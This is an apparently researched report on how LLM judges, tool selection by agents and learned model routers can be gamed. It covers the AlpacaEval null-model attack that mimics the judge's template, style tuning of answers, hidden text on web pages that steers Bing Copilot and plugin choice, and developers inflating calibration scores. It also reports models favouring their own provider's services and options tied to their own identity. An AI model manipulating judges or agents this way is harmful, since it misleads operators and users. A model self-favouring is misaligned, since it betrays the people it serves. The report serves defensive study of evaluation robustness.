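Texts that only praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful text imitated the layout of the template that presents answers to the judge, which disrupted the judge's comparison. This text alone won 76.8% of comparisons, and an automated search for a better opening raised that to 86.5%. The team wrote the text without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this.

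The null models are now mostly a historical warning, because anyone who reads the winning answer can see that it is nonsense, and software can recognize this kind of trick. In a test in *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), a detector caught every answer that tried to hijack the judge with planted instructions, but none of the answers whose style the team had tuned to the judge.

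### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval 2.0 tries to remove one advantage of style by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. The method is a regression, similar to Arena's style control. In simplified form,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × d)).

Here d is how much longer the model's answer is than the reference answer, b is how much the judge rewards length, and a is everything else that helps the model win. The method finds the a and b that best fit the verdicts, then calculates the win rate with d set to zero.

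Suppose a model's answers are one unit longer than the reference answers and win 60% of the time. The log-odds of winning, a + b, are then 0.405. If the length term b is 0.3, then a is 0.105 and the corrected win rate is 52.6%, so most of the model's lead came from length.

The correction also raises the win rates of short answers, which is why it failed against the null models. Their constant answer was short, so the correction added almost ten points to the raw win rate of 76.9%. For the version without the automated search, it added 17 points, raising 59.5% to 76.8%. The formula is based on the assumption that a short answer that wins must be very good, but the null model won for a reason unrelated to quality. A developer could exploit this more subtly by keeping answers short and adding other features that the judge favors, since both would raise the model's score.

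### Tuning the style of an answer

Yang and colleagues tested how far style alone can raise the score a language model gives when judging an answer. They started with answers from GPT-4.1 mini and had a helper model apply one of eight kinds of edit, such as adding emoji, turning text into a list, or making the answer longer. The judge scored the result, and a learning algorithm used the score to choose the next edit. The method kept the best version after 25 rounds. The judges were five models from 2024 and 2025, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

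The table shows how often this succeeded on factual questions, where style should matter least. Success means gaining at least one point on a nine-point scale or, in pairwise judging, changing the verdict to favor the edited answer.

| Method | AlpacaEval, single answer | AlpacaEval, pairwise | Arena-Hard, single answer | Arena-Hard, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity | 64% | 33% | 70% | 54% |
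| Repeated rewrites for clarity | 78% | 50% | 87% | 70% |
| Random style edits | 95% | 65% | 91% | 69% |
| Style edits chosen by the algorithm | 96% | 70% | 96% | 77% |

Some of these gains are probably luck. If a judge's scores vary from one reading to the next, the best of 25 tries will look better than the original, just as the best of 27 variants does on Arena. But style edits still beat repeated rewriting in three of the four tests, with the same number of tries. In most of the tests, the learning algorithm did only a little better than random edits, so a developer would not need anything sophisticated.

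It is less clear how much of this is gaming. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the edits preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Edits to format and length scored at or near the maximum, but edits that made an answer sound more authoritative scored only 0.72, so some of them changed more than style. A person might also prefer an answer with a list. The study shows that the judges' scores are easy to raise, but it can't show how much of the increase was undeserved.

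A developer would not normally get 25 tries at each answer, but it could train a model to write in the style that a known judge prefers. A router trained on that judge's verdicts might then pick up the same preference. How well this works depends on how similar the judges' preferences are. Yang and colleagues found that all five judges rewarded length and italics, while Gemini and Qwen rewarded special characters that o3-mini and DeepSeek penalized. Answers tuned to one judge usually did much worse with another. Changing judges without notice would therefore make it harder to tune a model's punctuation, but long answers would still have an advantage.

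The team also tried several defenses:

- A regression on style features, like Arena's, left the scores of the edited answers almost unchanged. A more flexible version with 18 features did no better.
- A second model read the judge's explanations and looked for signs that style had influenced the verdict. It flagged edited answers slightly less often than unedited ones.
- Choosing at random among three wordings of the judge's instructions cut the average gain from 3.11 points to 1.77.
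- Having another model rewrite every answer in a plain style before the judge saw it cut the edited answers' lead from 2.2 points to 0.4 on AlpacaEval, and from 2.4 to 0.1 on Arena-Hard.

Rewriting is clearly the best of these, probably because nobody has to know in advance which features the judge favors. But it requires an extra model call for every answer, and it lowered the scores of the unedited answers too, by 0.6 points on Arena-Hard. The rewriting model may also introduce errors or remove formatting that a user asked for. Rewriting seems to suit a leaderboard that compares models on factual questions, but not one that compares them on presentation.

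### Why adding judges helps less than expected

Another common defense is to let several judges vote. This works well if they make different mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Real panels seem to be about this bad. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. Together they were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that mixing families did not make errors independent. Asking the same Qwen model repeatedly was almost useless, with correlations of at least 0.94.

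A mixed panel still helps against family preference, because judges from other families dilute one judge's bias toward its own. The mix has to be balanced, though. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up from a balanced mix changed 18.5% of outcomes. And if all the judges favor long answers, adding more judges like them only makes the operator more confident in a biased result.

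### How agents choose tools

An agent that needs to send an email or look up the weather often has several tools that could do it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each tool's owner supplies a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts. The agent's software shows these to the language model, which picks a tool and fills in the fields.

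The model has no information about how well the tool works. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, point out that the protocol does not check tool descriptions and that most monitoring systems don't capture them. The descriptions resemble the keywords meta tag in that the selector reads them and the user usually doesn't.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested which parts of this text matter most. In a collection of 367,174 tools, they found 169 called "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters among them. They then wrote variants of tools for five tasks, including sending an email and placing an order, and gave them to five models:

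- GPT-5.4 mini
- Claude Sonnet 4.6
- Gemini 3.5 Flash
- DeepSeek V4 Pro
- Qwen3.7-Plus

In each main comparison, the tools differed only in the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the schema. The researchers used 50 requests per task and rotated the order of the tools. They then estimated the effects with the formula

P(model picks tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ exp(βx_j + γ_j),

where x is 1 if the tool has the more common or more detailed version of the text and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that version, and γ is the effect of the tool's place in the list.

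The schema mattered most. Among the statistically clear effects with three tools, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. If the order of the tools doesn't matter, a model picks a tool with an advantage of 3.82 over two others 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an advantage of 1.48. Explaining the parameters in a tool's description clearly raised its chance of being picked in 21 of 30 cases and never clearly lowered it. Tool names rarely mattered. When a model had only two tools for placing an order and they differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one listed at least 92% of the time.

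Some of these preferences make sense. Renaming the field "to" as "recipient_id" reduced a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, apparently because the new name implied an identification number and the models had only an email address. Renaming it "receiver" did little to reduce the share. When the user asked to copy someone in and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second.

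Clear field names make a tool easier to use correctly, so clarifying them is partly a real improvement. But all the tools in the main comparisons could do the task, and a model that nearly always picks the one with the tidier schema isn't choosing by speed or reliability. The experiments also stopped once the model had picked a tool, so they don't show whether the tools it picked most often would have caused fewer errors.

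Deliberately editing tool descriptions can have a larger effect. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Faghih and colleagues in which such edits increased a tool's usage more than tenfold.

### When every competitor manipulates

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested manipulation on commercial products. They published web pages for made-up cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Bing recommended a made-up camera 34% of the time. After the researchers added hidden text addressed to the language model, this rose to 59%, slightly above the 58% for the real cameras. In a similar experiment with news plugins, which fetch articles, GPT-4 and Claude were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a manipulated plugin as other news plugins.

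Some of these manipulations contained no instructions. Wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors worked, although merely calling the plugin the best news source on the internet did not. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss such claims. Nestaas and colleagues also doubt that one can always separate manipulation from ordinary SEO, since search engines have long encouraged site owners to match their pages to what people search for.

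The researchers then let several competitors manipulate at once and found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. A hypothetical example with two tools shows the payoffs. The numbers are how many of 100 requests each tool gets, and the agent uses neither tool for the rest.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
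| A is honest | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 70 |
| A manipulates | A gets 70, B gets 20 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Whatever B does, A gets more requests by manipulating, and the same is true for B. If both manipulate, each gets 35 requests instead of 50.

In the real experiment, four products competed on Bing and on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the payoff was how often the search engine recommended a product. Nestaas and colleagues report that an honest seller always had a reason to start manipulating too, but that recommendation rates for all the products fell as manipulation spread. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity used, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated. With news plugins, Claude went back to a neutral source or chose none. A second manipulator in the plugin test apparently eliminated the first one's advantage without gaining much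 itself.

These models date from 2024, and Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem, so the exact rates are out of date, but the incentives remain. Link spam had a similar structure, except that a search engine could still fill its first page no matter how much spam there was. When a language model refuses to choose, all the sellers get nothing, so they share an interest in a rule against manipulation, though none can enforce it alone.

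The operator could enforce such a rule by removing any tool or page that benefits from manipulation. But then, as with negative SEO, a company could plant text promoting a competitor to get that competitor removed. In another experiment, Nestaas and colleagues promoted a news site by planting text on an unrelated page. This worked in at most a quarter of attempts on Bing, and in 80% of the successes Bing did not mention the page with the planted text.

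### Do language models favor their maker's products?

A language model may also favor a product without any manipulation by the seller. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write code that needed an outside service offered by several large companies, such as file storage or speech recognition. Ten of the models came from companies that offer such services or have close ties to a company that does. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as a comparison, since any model might choose a popular service.

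When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as an agent, it chose Google's services 71.4% of the time. The three comparison models averaged 32.2%, which is 39.2 percentage points lower.

| Model and affiliated services | Preference in a single answer | Preference as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI and Microsoft) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
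| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI and Microsoft) | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 |

The preference was stronger in agents, which choose more services and whose individual choices people are less likely to check. Within a project, if Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service for the first file, it also used Google for about 90% of later, unrelated tasks. In matching cases, comparison models that had also chosen Google first stayed with it only about 45% of the time.

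One exception to the pattern was Amazon's smaller Nova-2 Lite, which chose Amazon's services 13.8 points less often than the comparison models when giving single answers. Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent. A company's training data may simply include more of its own documentation. A competitor would lose the business either way, but the remedy would differ because there might be no instruction to remove.

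Only two of the 20 scenarios involved choosing a hosted AI model or a platform for running one, and the averages combine these with the other 18. No study seems to have isolated which AI models coding agents install when a program needs one. The closest evidence comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. Some options were linked to the rating model's own identity, such as a chatbot that ran on GPT. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity they treated as their own. This seems to conflict with Ansari and colleagues' finding that names slightly weakened the bias, possibly because their judges had full answers to read, while a model with only a short description may rely more on the name.

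Sellers also compete with the agent itself. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects, without naming any tools. The agent's most common single choice was to write custom code instead of using an existing product. In October, Ong and Vikati's organization, Amplifying (2026), reported that OpenAI's agent Dots defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds apps, while Meta's agent Muse built apps on the local machine from the same prompt. A better description may not help a seller much if the agent doesn't look for outside products.

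### Replacing claims with measurements

Plain rewriting worked well for answers, so an operator might try it on tool descriptions too. Shen and colleagues recommend filtering out text that could bias the choice, but they did not test this, and there seems to be no published test of neutral rewriting for tools. Rewriting would probably remove boasts and hidden instructions. It would not remove false claims, such as a statement that a tool covers every airline, because neutral wording does not make a claim more reliable.

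Rewriting the description would also leave the schema unchanged, and the schema had the largest effect in the experiments by Li and colleagues. An operator can't just rename a tool's fields, because the tool would stop working. The operator could instead show the model one standard form for each task and translate the completed form for whichever tool it uses. This would be practical for common tasks such as sending email, but less so for tools that do something unusual.

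Once several tools look the same to the model, the operator has to choose between them on other grounds. It could record how often each tool succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs, and use those figures in place of the seller's claims. To compare the tools fairly, it would have to assign some requests at random. It would need to send roughly 700 requests to each of two tools to have an 80% chance of detecting that one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 85%. A popular email tool might receive that many requests within minutes, but a tool for reading medieval land records might never receive enough.

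Descriptions would still be useful, because a tool's success rate for sending email doesn't show whether it can copy someone in. The models in that experiment were good at recognizing which tool met a specific requirement, and a false claim that a tool met one would soon show up as failed requests. An operator could therefore use descriptions to find the tools that fit a request and measured results to choose among them.

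This works best where software can check the result, such as whether an email arrived. The quality of an essay or a piece of legal advice is a matter of judgment. If the operator uses a judge model to decide what counts as success, length and style can influence the measurements as well.

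## Learned routers: what a model developer could tune, and who would gain

Learned routers already choose AI models by measured results. Before deploying a router, its operator tests every candidate model on sample prompts and trains the router to predict which model will succeed on a new prompt. This process doesn't use developers' claims about their own models, but a developer can still try to influence the tests.

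### From sample prompts to a decision rule

Building a learned router usually takes four steps:

1. The operator gathers a calibration set, often a few thousand prompts that should resemble its users' requests.
2. It sends every prompt to every candidate model, grades the answers and records what each one cost.
3. It trains a predictor, which estimates each model's chance of success and its cost on a prompt that nobody has tested.
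4. For each real request, the router picks the model with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × predicted cost.

The number λ is how much success the operator will give up to save a dollar. With only two models, the router uses the expensive one whenever its predicted success exceeds the cheaper one's by more than λ times the difference in cost.

Grading takes a lot of work. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on 2,508 training prompts in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, producing about 65,000 answers. When software can't check the answers, the operator usually needs a judge model.

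A predictor can be right on average and still be useless. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model succeeds on 90% of requests and an expensive one on 99%, and the router predicts 90% for the cheap model every time. Because that prediction doesn't distinguish the requests the cheap model will fail, the router would have to send a random 89% of requests to the expensive model to reach 98% overall. Even if the expensive model costs 25 times as much, this saves only about 11% compared with using it for every request.

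### Nearest neighbors, classifiers and language models

A nearest-neighbor router turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks up the calibration prompts closest to the new one. If the 20 closest prompts are about French taxes and a model answered 17 of them correctly, the router predicts an 85% chance that the model will answer the new prompt correctly.

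A classifier router uses a small neural network instead. RouteLLM, an open-source router, comes in several versions trained on 80,000 Arena battles and 120,000 comparisons made with GPT-4's help. Each version predicts how likely a strong model is to beat a weak one on a given prompt.

A language model can also do the routing. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, gave a small Qwen model a catalog of other models with descriptions and prices, and let it either answer a question itself or pass it on. They trained it by trial and error with the reward

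reward = S × (K − λC),

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the total cost, and K is a fixed bonus. A wrong answer earns nothing however cheap it was. The team kept changing the catalog and the prices during training so that the router would not simply memorize them.

These designs differ in how an operator adds a new model. With nearest neighbors, the operator runs the new model on the calibration prompts and adds the results to the table, and *Federate the Router* (2026) points out that this requires no retraining. A classifier often needs retraining. A language model used as the router may need only a new catalog entry, but if the developer writes that entry, the developer's claims again factor into the routing decision.

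The type of predictor doesn't seem to determine how good a router is. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 12 routers on about 8,400 questions and scored each on a combination of accuracy and cost. A nearest-neighbor router scored 55.8, a simple neural network 57.8 and RouteLLM 58.0. The best router, MIRT-BERT (67.3), and the worst (35.2) were both academic designs. Some of these differences arise because the routers did not all choose from the same models.

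### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) announced a commercial router on 30 September. A classifier on Cloudflare's network scores each request, and the router weighs each model's expected quality against the cost of its tokens. A model developer can't change how complex or risky a user's request is, but it could influence Cloudflare's estimate of how well its model handles such requests.

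Cloudflare's result, a success rate ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost, doesn't by itself show that the classifier is any good. Cloudflare could have sent a random third of requests to Opus and the rest to a model that costs almost nothing. This would also cost about a third as much as Opus alone, and it would match the router's success rate if the cheap model came within 15 points of Opus. Whether such a model exists depends on the benchmark, but several cheap models in 2026 are close to the best on ordinary tasks.

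InfoQ reports that practitioners also asked how well the score for stakes would work over a long agent session. A trivial-looking message such as "yes, go ahead" may approve a bank transfer that the user and the agent discussed an hour earlier.

### How two points can move all the traffic

Suppose model A completes 80% of tasks at $1 each, and model B completes 84% at $2. The router picks the model with the highest success rate after subtracting 0.03 per dollar. A scores 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 and B scores 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78, so the router sends every task to B.

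A's developer now raises its result on the calibration set to 82% without making the model any better for users. A's score rises to 0.79, and all the traffic moves to A. Out of every 1,000 tasks, users get 40 fewer completed tasks. Whoever pays the bill saves $1,000, which is worth 30 completed tasks at the router's exchange rate, so the net loss is equivalent to 10 tasks. If a company pays the bill and its customers see the failures, the customers bear the whole loss and the company may be happy with the result.

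If A had really improved to 82%, the same switch would have been correct, because users would lose 20 completed tasks and the saving would be worth 30 completed tasks.

An operator can soften the jump by splitting the traffic according to how close the scores are, for example with

A's share = 1 / (1 + e^((score of B − score of A)/0.02)).

| Rule | A's measured success | Tasks sent to A | Tasks completed, of 1,000 | A's revenue |
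|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 80% | 0 | 840 | $0 |
| Winner takes all | 82% | 1,000 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Split | 80% | 378 | 825 | $378 |
| Split | 82% | 622 | 815 | $622 |

With the split, users lose 10 completed tasks to gaming instead of 40. But they also lose 15 tasks when nobody is gaming, because some of the traffic always goes to the weaker model. Counting the money saved as well, the split is worthwhile only if A's score is more likely inflated than not. A better argument for the split is that gaming earns A's developer only about a quarter as much. If the tuning costs $500 for every thousand tasks, it is profitable under the first rule but loses money under the second.

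In practice a router makes a separate prediction for each prompt, so an extra two points should shift only the prompts where A was already close to being chosen. All the traffic would shift at once only if the router treated the prompts as interchangeable.

### The Ethereum Foundation project

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a research project on this kind of tuning. The project proposed to optimize a model's parameters so that routers send it more and better queries, "akin to search engine optimization". It asked three questions:

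- Can a developer fine-tune a small model to receive more queries?
- How would this affect users' welfare and the system's costs?
- How much computing would the training take?

The project planned to study these questions with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The project's summary describes optimizing a model in response to the router's behavior, so presumably the router goes first. In the example above, the router would announce its rule, and A's developer would then calculate whether two extra points are worth what they cost. A well-designed router would account for this response and might use a different rule from the start.

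The project is related to the blockchain foundation's broader problem statement, *ROP 12 Credible LLM Markets and AI MEV*, which is about whether people can trust the markets that match users with AI models. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit someone can make on a blockchain by deciding which transactions go first. A router has a similar position because it decides which model gets each request.

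The project doesn't seem to have published any results, and no one else seems to have published an experiment in which a developer tuned a model and a real router then sent it more traffic.

### What a developer could tune

The most useful thing a developer could do is make its model much better at something, such as tax law, and hope that routers notice. But Wang and colleagues found surprisingly little specialization to notice. They first assumed that each model has a single ability θ and each question a single difficulty d, so that the chance of success is

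σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

They then let each model have up to eight additional strengths and weaknesses, which only reduced the average prediction error from 0.27 to 0.24. Even a router given the exact difficulty of every question gained at most one percentage point from having more than two models to choose from. The team notes that specialization can still matter among the very best models, and that it mattered more in older, more varied collections. A tax model might still do well with accountants who choose it directly.

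Fitting the calibration prompts is probably easier, especially if the operator took them from public benchmarks. The developer of an expensive model has most to gain from fitting moderately hard prompts, where the model's lead might justify its price. By the formula above, a model with an ability of 2 leads a model with an ability of 0 by 46 percentage points on a question with a difficulty of 1. On a question with a difficulty of 5, it leads by only 4 points because both models usually fail. The lead is also small on very easy questions, since both usually succeed.

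A developer could also train its model to write shorter answers. Many routers count what each answer costs, so a model that uses half as many tokens looks much cheaper. The savings can be large. Wang and colleagues used an expensive model for a fifth of the questions and a cheap one for the rest. When they chose the fifth with the shortest answers instead of the hardest fifth, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower, at 1.5% of the cost. Shorter answers are better if the model leaves out padding, but not if it leaves out a warning the user needed. If a judge model grades the calibration answers, the developer can also tune its model's style to suit the judge.

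### Price cuts and auctions

A's developer could also win the traffic honestly by cutting its price to 66 cents per task, which would put A's score just above 0.78. The cut would cost the developer a third of its revenue per task, so inflating the score by two points is more attractive if it costs little and nobody finds out.

If A's developer has inflated A's score to 0.79, B's developer can win back everything it lost by lowering B's price from $2 to $1.66. Customers then get the better model for less money, and B's developer pays for A's gaming. This works only if $1.66 still covers B's costs.

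Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, studied pricing with data from OpenRouter. In their model, a seller sets a price, and users then divide their tokens among the sellers to minimize

price + congestion + delay − perceived value,

with weights that the team estimated from real traffic. The model fits the traffic well, with an R² of 0.90, and the team's software found prices that earn over 95% of the maximum profit. However, it sets the price of one seller while the competitors' prices stay the same. If every seller used it, the results could be quite different. Perceived value also includes brand reputation, so a seller could raise it with advertising.

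Another proposal makes developers bet on their own predictions. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, have each seller state its chance of success on a task and its cost. The seller with the highest stated surplus wins, meaning the value of a success times the stated chance, minus the cost. The buyer then evaluates the answer and pays

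value of a success × result − the runner-up's surplus,

where the result is 1 if the evaluator accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.

In the earlier example, 0.03 per dollar means that a success is worth $33.33. Suppose that $1 and $2 are now the sellers' own costs. If both are honest, A's surplus is $25.67 and B's is $26, so B wins. A's seller could try to win in two ways:

- It could claim an 82% chance of success when the evaluator will accept only 80% of its answers. A wins, but its average payment is 0.80 × $33.33 − $26 = $0.67. Its cost is $1, so it loses 33 cents per task.
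- It could train A so that the evaluator accepts 82% of its answers, although only 80% satisfy the users. The average payment is now $1.33, and the seller makes 33 cents per task.

The auction therefore penalizes sellers for overclaiming but rewards them for pleasing the buyer's evaluator. Chen and colleagues note that a seller bids according to what it expects the evaluator to accept, rather than what is true. They prove a limit on how much an imperfect evaluator can reduce welfare, but their analysis takes the evaluator's mistakes as given and doesn't cover sellers that train their models to exploit them. Sellers would also have to deposit money in advance, because in this example a seller whose answer fails owes the buyer about $26. This might keep small developers out.

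### What game theory adds

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) gave this kind of problem its standard form. An operator publishes a rule, and candidates then change their measured features whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Their true quality stays the same, so every change is gaming. For a broad class of cost functions, the paper shows how to efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule. In simple cases, the operator raises the pass mark by about as much as candidates would find it worthwhile to inflate their scores. A router that expects two points of inflation from A could subtract two points from A's score, but this would be unfair if the score was not inflated.

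If both developers inflate their scores by two points, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.80, so B gets the traffic again. Users lose nothing, but both developers have paid for the tuning. Users are harmed when one developer games the router more than another does, which is likely if some developers have more data, more money or fewer scruples.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) also allows for honest effort. Candidates in its model divide limited effort among activities, each of which raises some of the measured features. A rule can't encourage an honest activity if some other activity raises all the same features for less effort. If any sensible rule can encourage an honest activity, a weighted sum of the features can too.

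Suppose a day of general training raises a model's success on calibration prompts by 0.03 points, whether the prompts are public or hidden. A day of drilling on the public prompts raises the public score by 0.1 points but doesn't change the hidden score. If the public prompts have a weight of w in the total score, drilling raises the total by 0.1w and general training raises it by 0.03. General training is the better use of the day only if w is less than 0.3, which means the hidden prompts must have more than 70% of the weight.

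Search engines traditionally rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, which is the best order for pages that never change. But publishers change their pages in response to rankings, and *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proves that the traditional order can then be worse for users than another one. Adding randomness to the ranking sometimes makes users better off overall. Splitting traffic may therefore have an advantage that the table above leaves out, because it keeps both models' quality fixed.

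All of this is theory, and none of these three papers is about routers. Experiments have shown that developers can raise the signals that routers learn from. For example, style edits swayed judge models, and Arena data raised a small model's win rate. Experiments also show that real routers rely on crude features of a prompt. A developer could plausibly combine these two findings, but how much traffic that would gain is unknown.

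### Crude categories

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested routers on tasks so simple that a weak model does as well as a strong one. A good router would send nearly all of these tasks to the weak model. The first three routers in the table are versions of RouteLLM.

| Router | Simple code sent to the strong model | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple math | Translation |
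|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Language model | 92% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Amazon's router for Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 65% |
| Amazon's router for Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 80% |

The RouteLLM versions seem to have learned to send code and math to the strong model, even when the problem is easy. Amazon's routers made finer distinctions for code, but the comparison isn't exact because they chose between different models from RouteLLM's. Two of the RouteLLM versions also sent more than 90% of harmful requests to the weak model, which was easier to trick into answering them.

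Wang and colleagues found similar behavior in six newer commercial routers, including ones from OpenRouter, Microsoft and vLLM, which they tested in 14 settings. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to the same model, and their choices were at most weakly related to a question's difficulty. This makes the sudden jump in the example more realistic. If a router treats all coding requests alike, a developer whose model gains two points on coding prompts may win the whole category, including the tasks on which its model is worse.

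The same team compared each router with a random mix of two models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, at the same cost. None of the routers beat the random mix. vLLM's router came closest, within a point, but it had the advantage of learning from the team's own training data. Orca's was furthest behind, by 10.5 points. The random mix was hard to beat because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. The tests used single English questions from benchmarks, so routers may do better on real traffic.

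With older models there was much more to gain, but routers missed most of it. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) reports that RouteLLM was 1.3 points less accurate than random mixing, and a router from Not Diamond was 1.1 points more accurate. A router with perfect foresight would have beaten random mixing by 17 and 14 points, respectively. LiteLLM got a more favorable result when testing its own product. Its *Auto Routing Benchmark* reports that its router based on the meaning of prompts did significantly better than a shuffled version with the same cost, but its router based on complexity rules did not.

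If a random mix of two good models is about as accurate as most routers, a developer's traffic depends heavily on whether the operator lets the router choose that developer's model. Developers may then gain more from impressing the operator once, with a good benchmark score or a low price, than from tuning their models to the router's predictions.

### Concentration and feedback

Routers also tend to favor whichever model looks strongest. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that as customers' budgets increased, routers increasingly chose the strongest and most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would have done as well. The leading model can get most of the traffic, as when Arena's Max sent 62% of image questions to a single model. A larger share for the leader gives a close competitor more to gain from the extra point that would put it ahead, whether or not it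 gets that point honestly.

The leader may also stay ahead because a router that updates its predictions from live traffic gets data only on the models it picks. Suppose that B succeeds on 84% of tasks and that a new model, C, succeeds on 85%. The operator tries C on 20 tasks and then always uses the model with the better record. There is a 35% chance that C completes at most 16 of the 20, or 80%. The router would then never use C again, so it would get no new data to correct its estimate.

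This gives developers a reason to make a good first impression. A developer could offer extra computing power or a low price during the trial, then cut the computing power or raise the price later. The router would eventually detect the change if it keeps measuring results, but the developer would already have received the traffic.

### Exploration traffic

The standard remedy for bad luck in a trial is exploration traffic, a small random share of requests that the router sends to models it wouldn't otherwise pick. *Auto Router v2* (Dholakia, 2026) lists one method, Thompson sampling, among the features of LiteLLM's router. The router keeps a range of plausible success rates for each model, draws a random number from each range, and picks the model with the highest draw. A model with a short record has a wide range, so it sometimes gets another chance, while a model that has failed hundreds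 of times almost never does.

Exploration loses little when the models perform almost equally well. In the earlier example, each task that goes to A instead of B loses the equivalent of 0.01 completed tasks, so a router that explores with 2% of 100,000 tasks loses the equivalent of 20. The loss is much larger if the alternative is bad, and few hospitals would want to explore with questions about drug doses. An operator can exclude such requests, but then it learns nothing about how the models handle them.

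Exploration also helps against gaming, because the developer can't tell which requests are part of the measurement and so has to make the model answer all of them well. After A's inflated score wins it all the traffic, about 3,000 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of showing that its true success rate is below 82%. Exploration also keeps the record of B up to date, so the router can compare A with B's current performance.

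As with measuring tools, this works only if the operator can tell which tasks succeeded. If the operator relies on a judge model for that, more traffic won't correct the judge model's errors.

Averages can also hide a failure that affects few people. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that succeeds on 99% of requests but fails every question about one type of drug interaction. A router that only has to stay within 1% of the expensive model's quality could send every request to the cheap one. They suggest setting a minimum quality for each group of requests that matters. A developer could then no longer offset failures in one group with better results in another, though the operator would need enough data on each group.

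### Hidden prompts and router benchmarks

Keeping the calibration prompts secret is an obvious defense against drilling, but this is hard with proprietary models because the operator has to send the prompts to the developer's servers to run the test. A developer that can recognize the operator's account could save the prompts for training. With open-weight models, the operator can avoid this by running the tests on its own computers. With proprietary models, it could mix the test prompts into ordinary traffic and replace them regularly.

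Hidden prompts also have to resemble the real work. Srivastava (2026), in *Best LLM Routers In 2026*, cites a test from June in which four learned routers succeeded on 46% to 47% of the coding tasks their makers had calibrated them on. On unfamiliar tasks involving whole software projects, they succeeded on 9% to 21%, compared with 31% for picking models at random. This is fairly weak evidence, because Srivastava works for a company that sells AI services and the article reports someone else's benchmark. But it fits the finding that routers mostly learn categories, which would help little with a new kind of task.

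Open benchmarks let customers check how good a router is before they send it their traffic. In RouterArena, the router only names a model, and the benchmark's operators run that model themselves. They also reword prompts and add typos to see whether the router's choice changes. The overall score weights accuracy much more heavily than cost. For a router with 70% accuracy and a cost score of 0.6, halving its cost adds 0.7 points, while one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.9.

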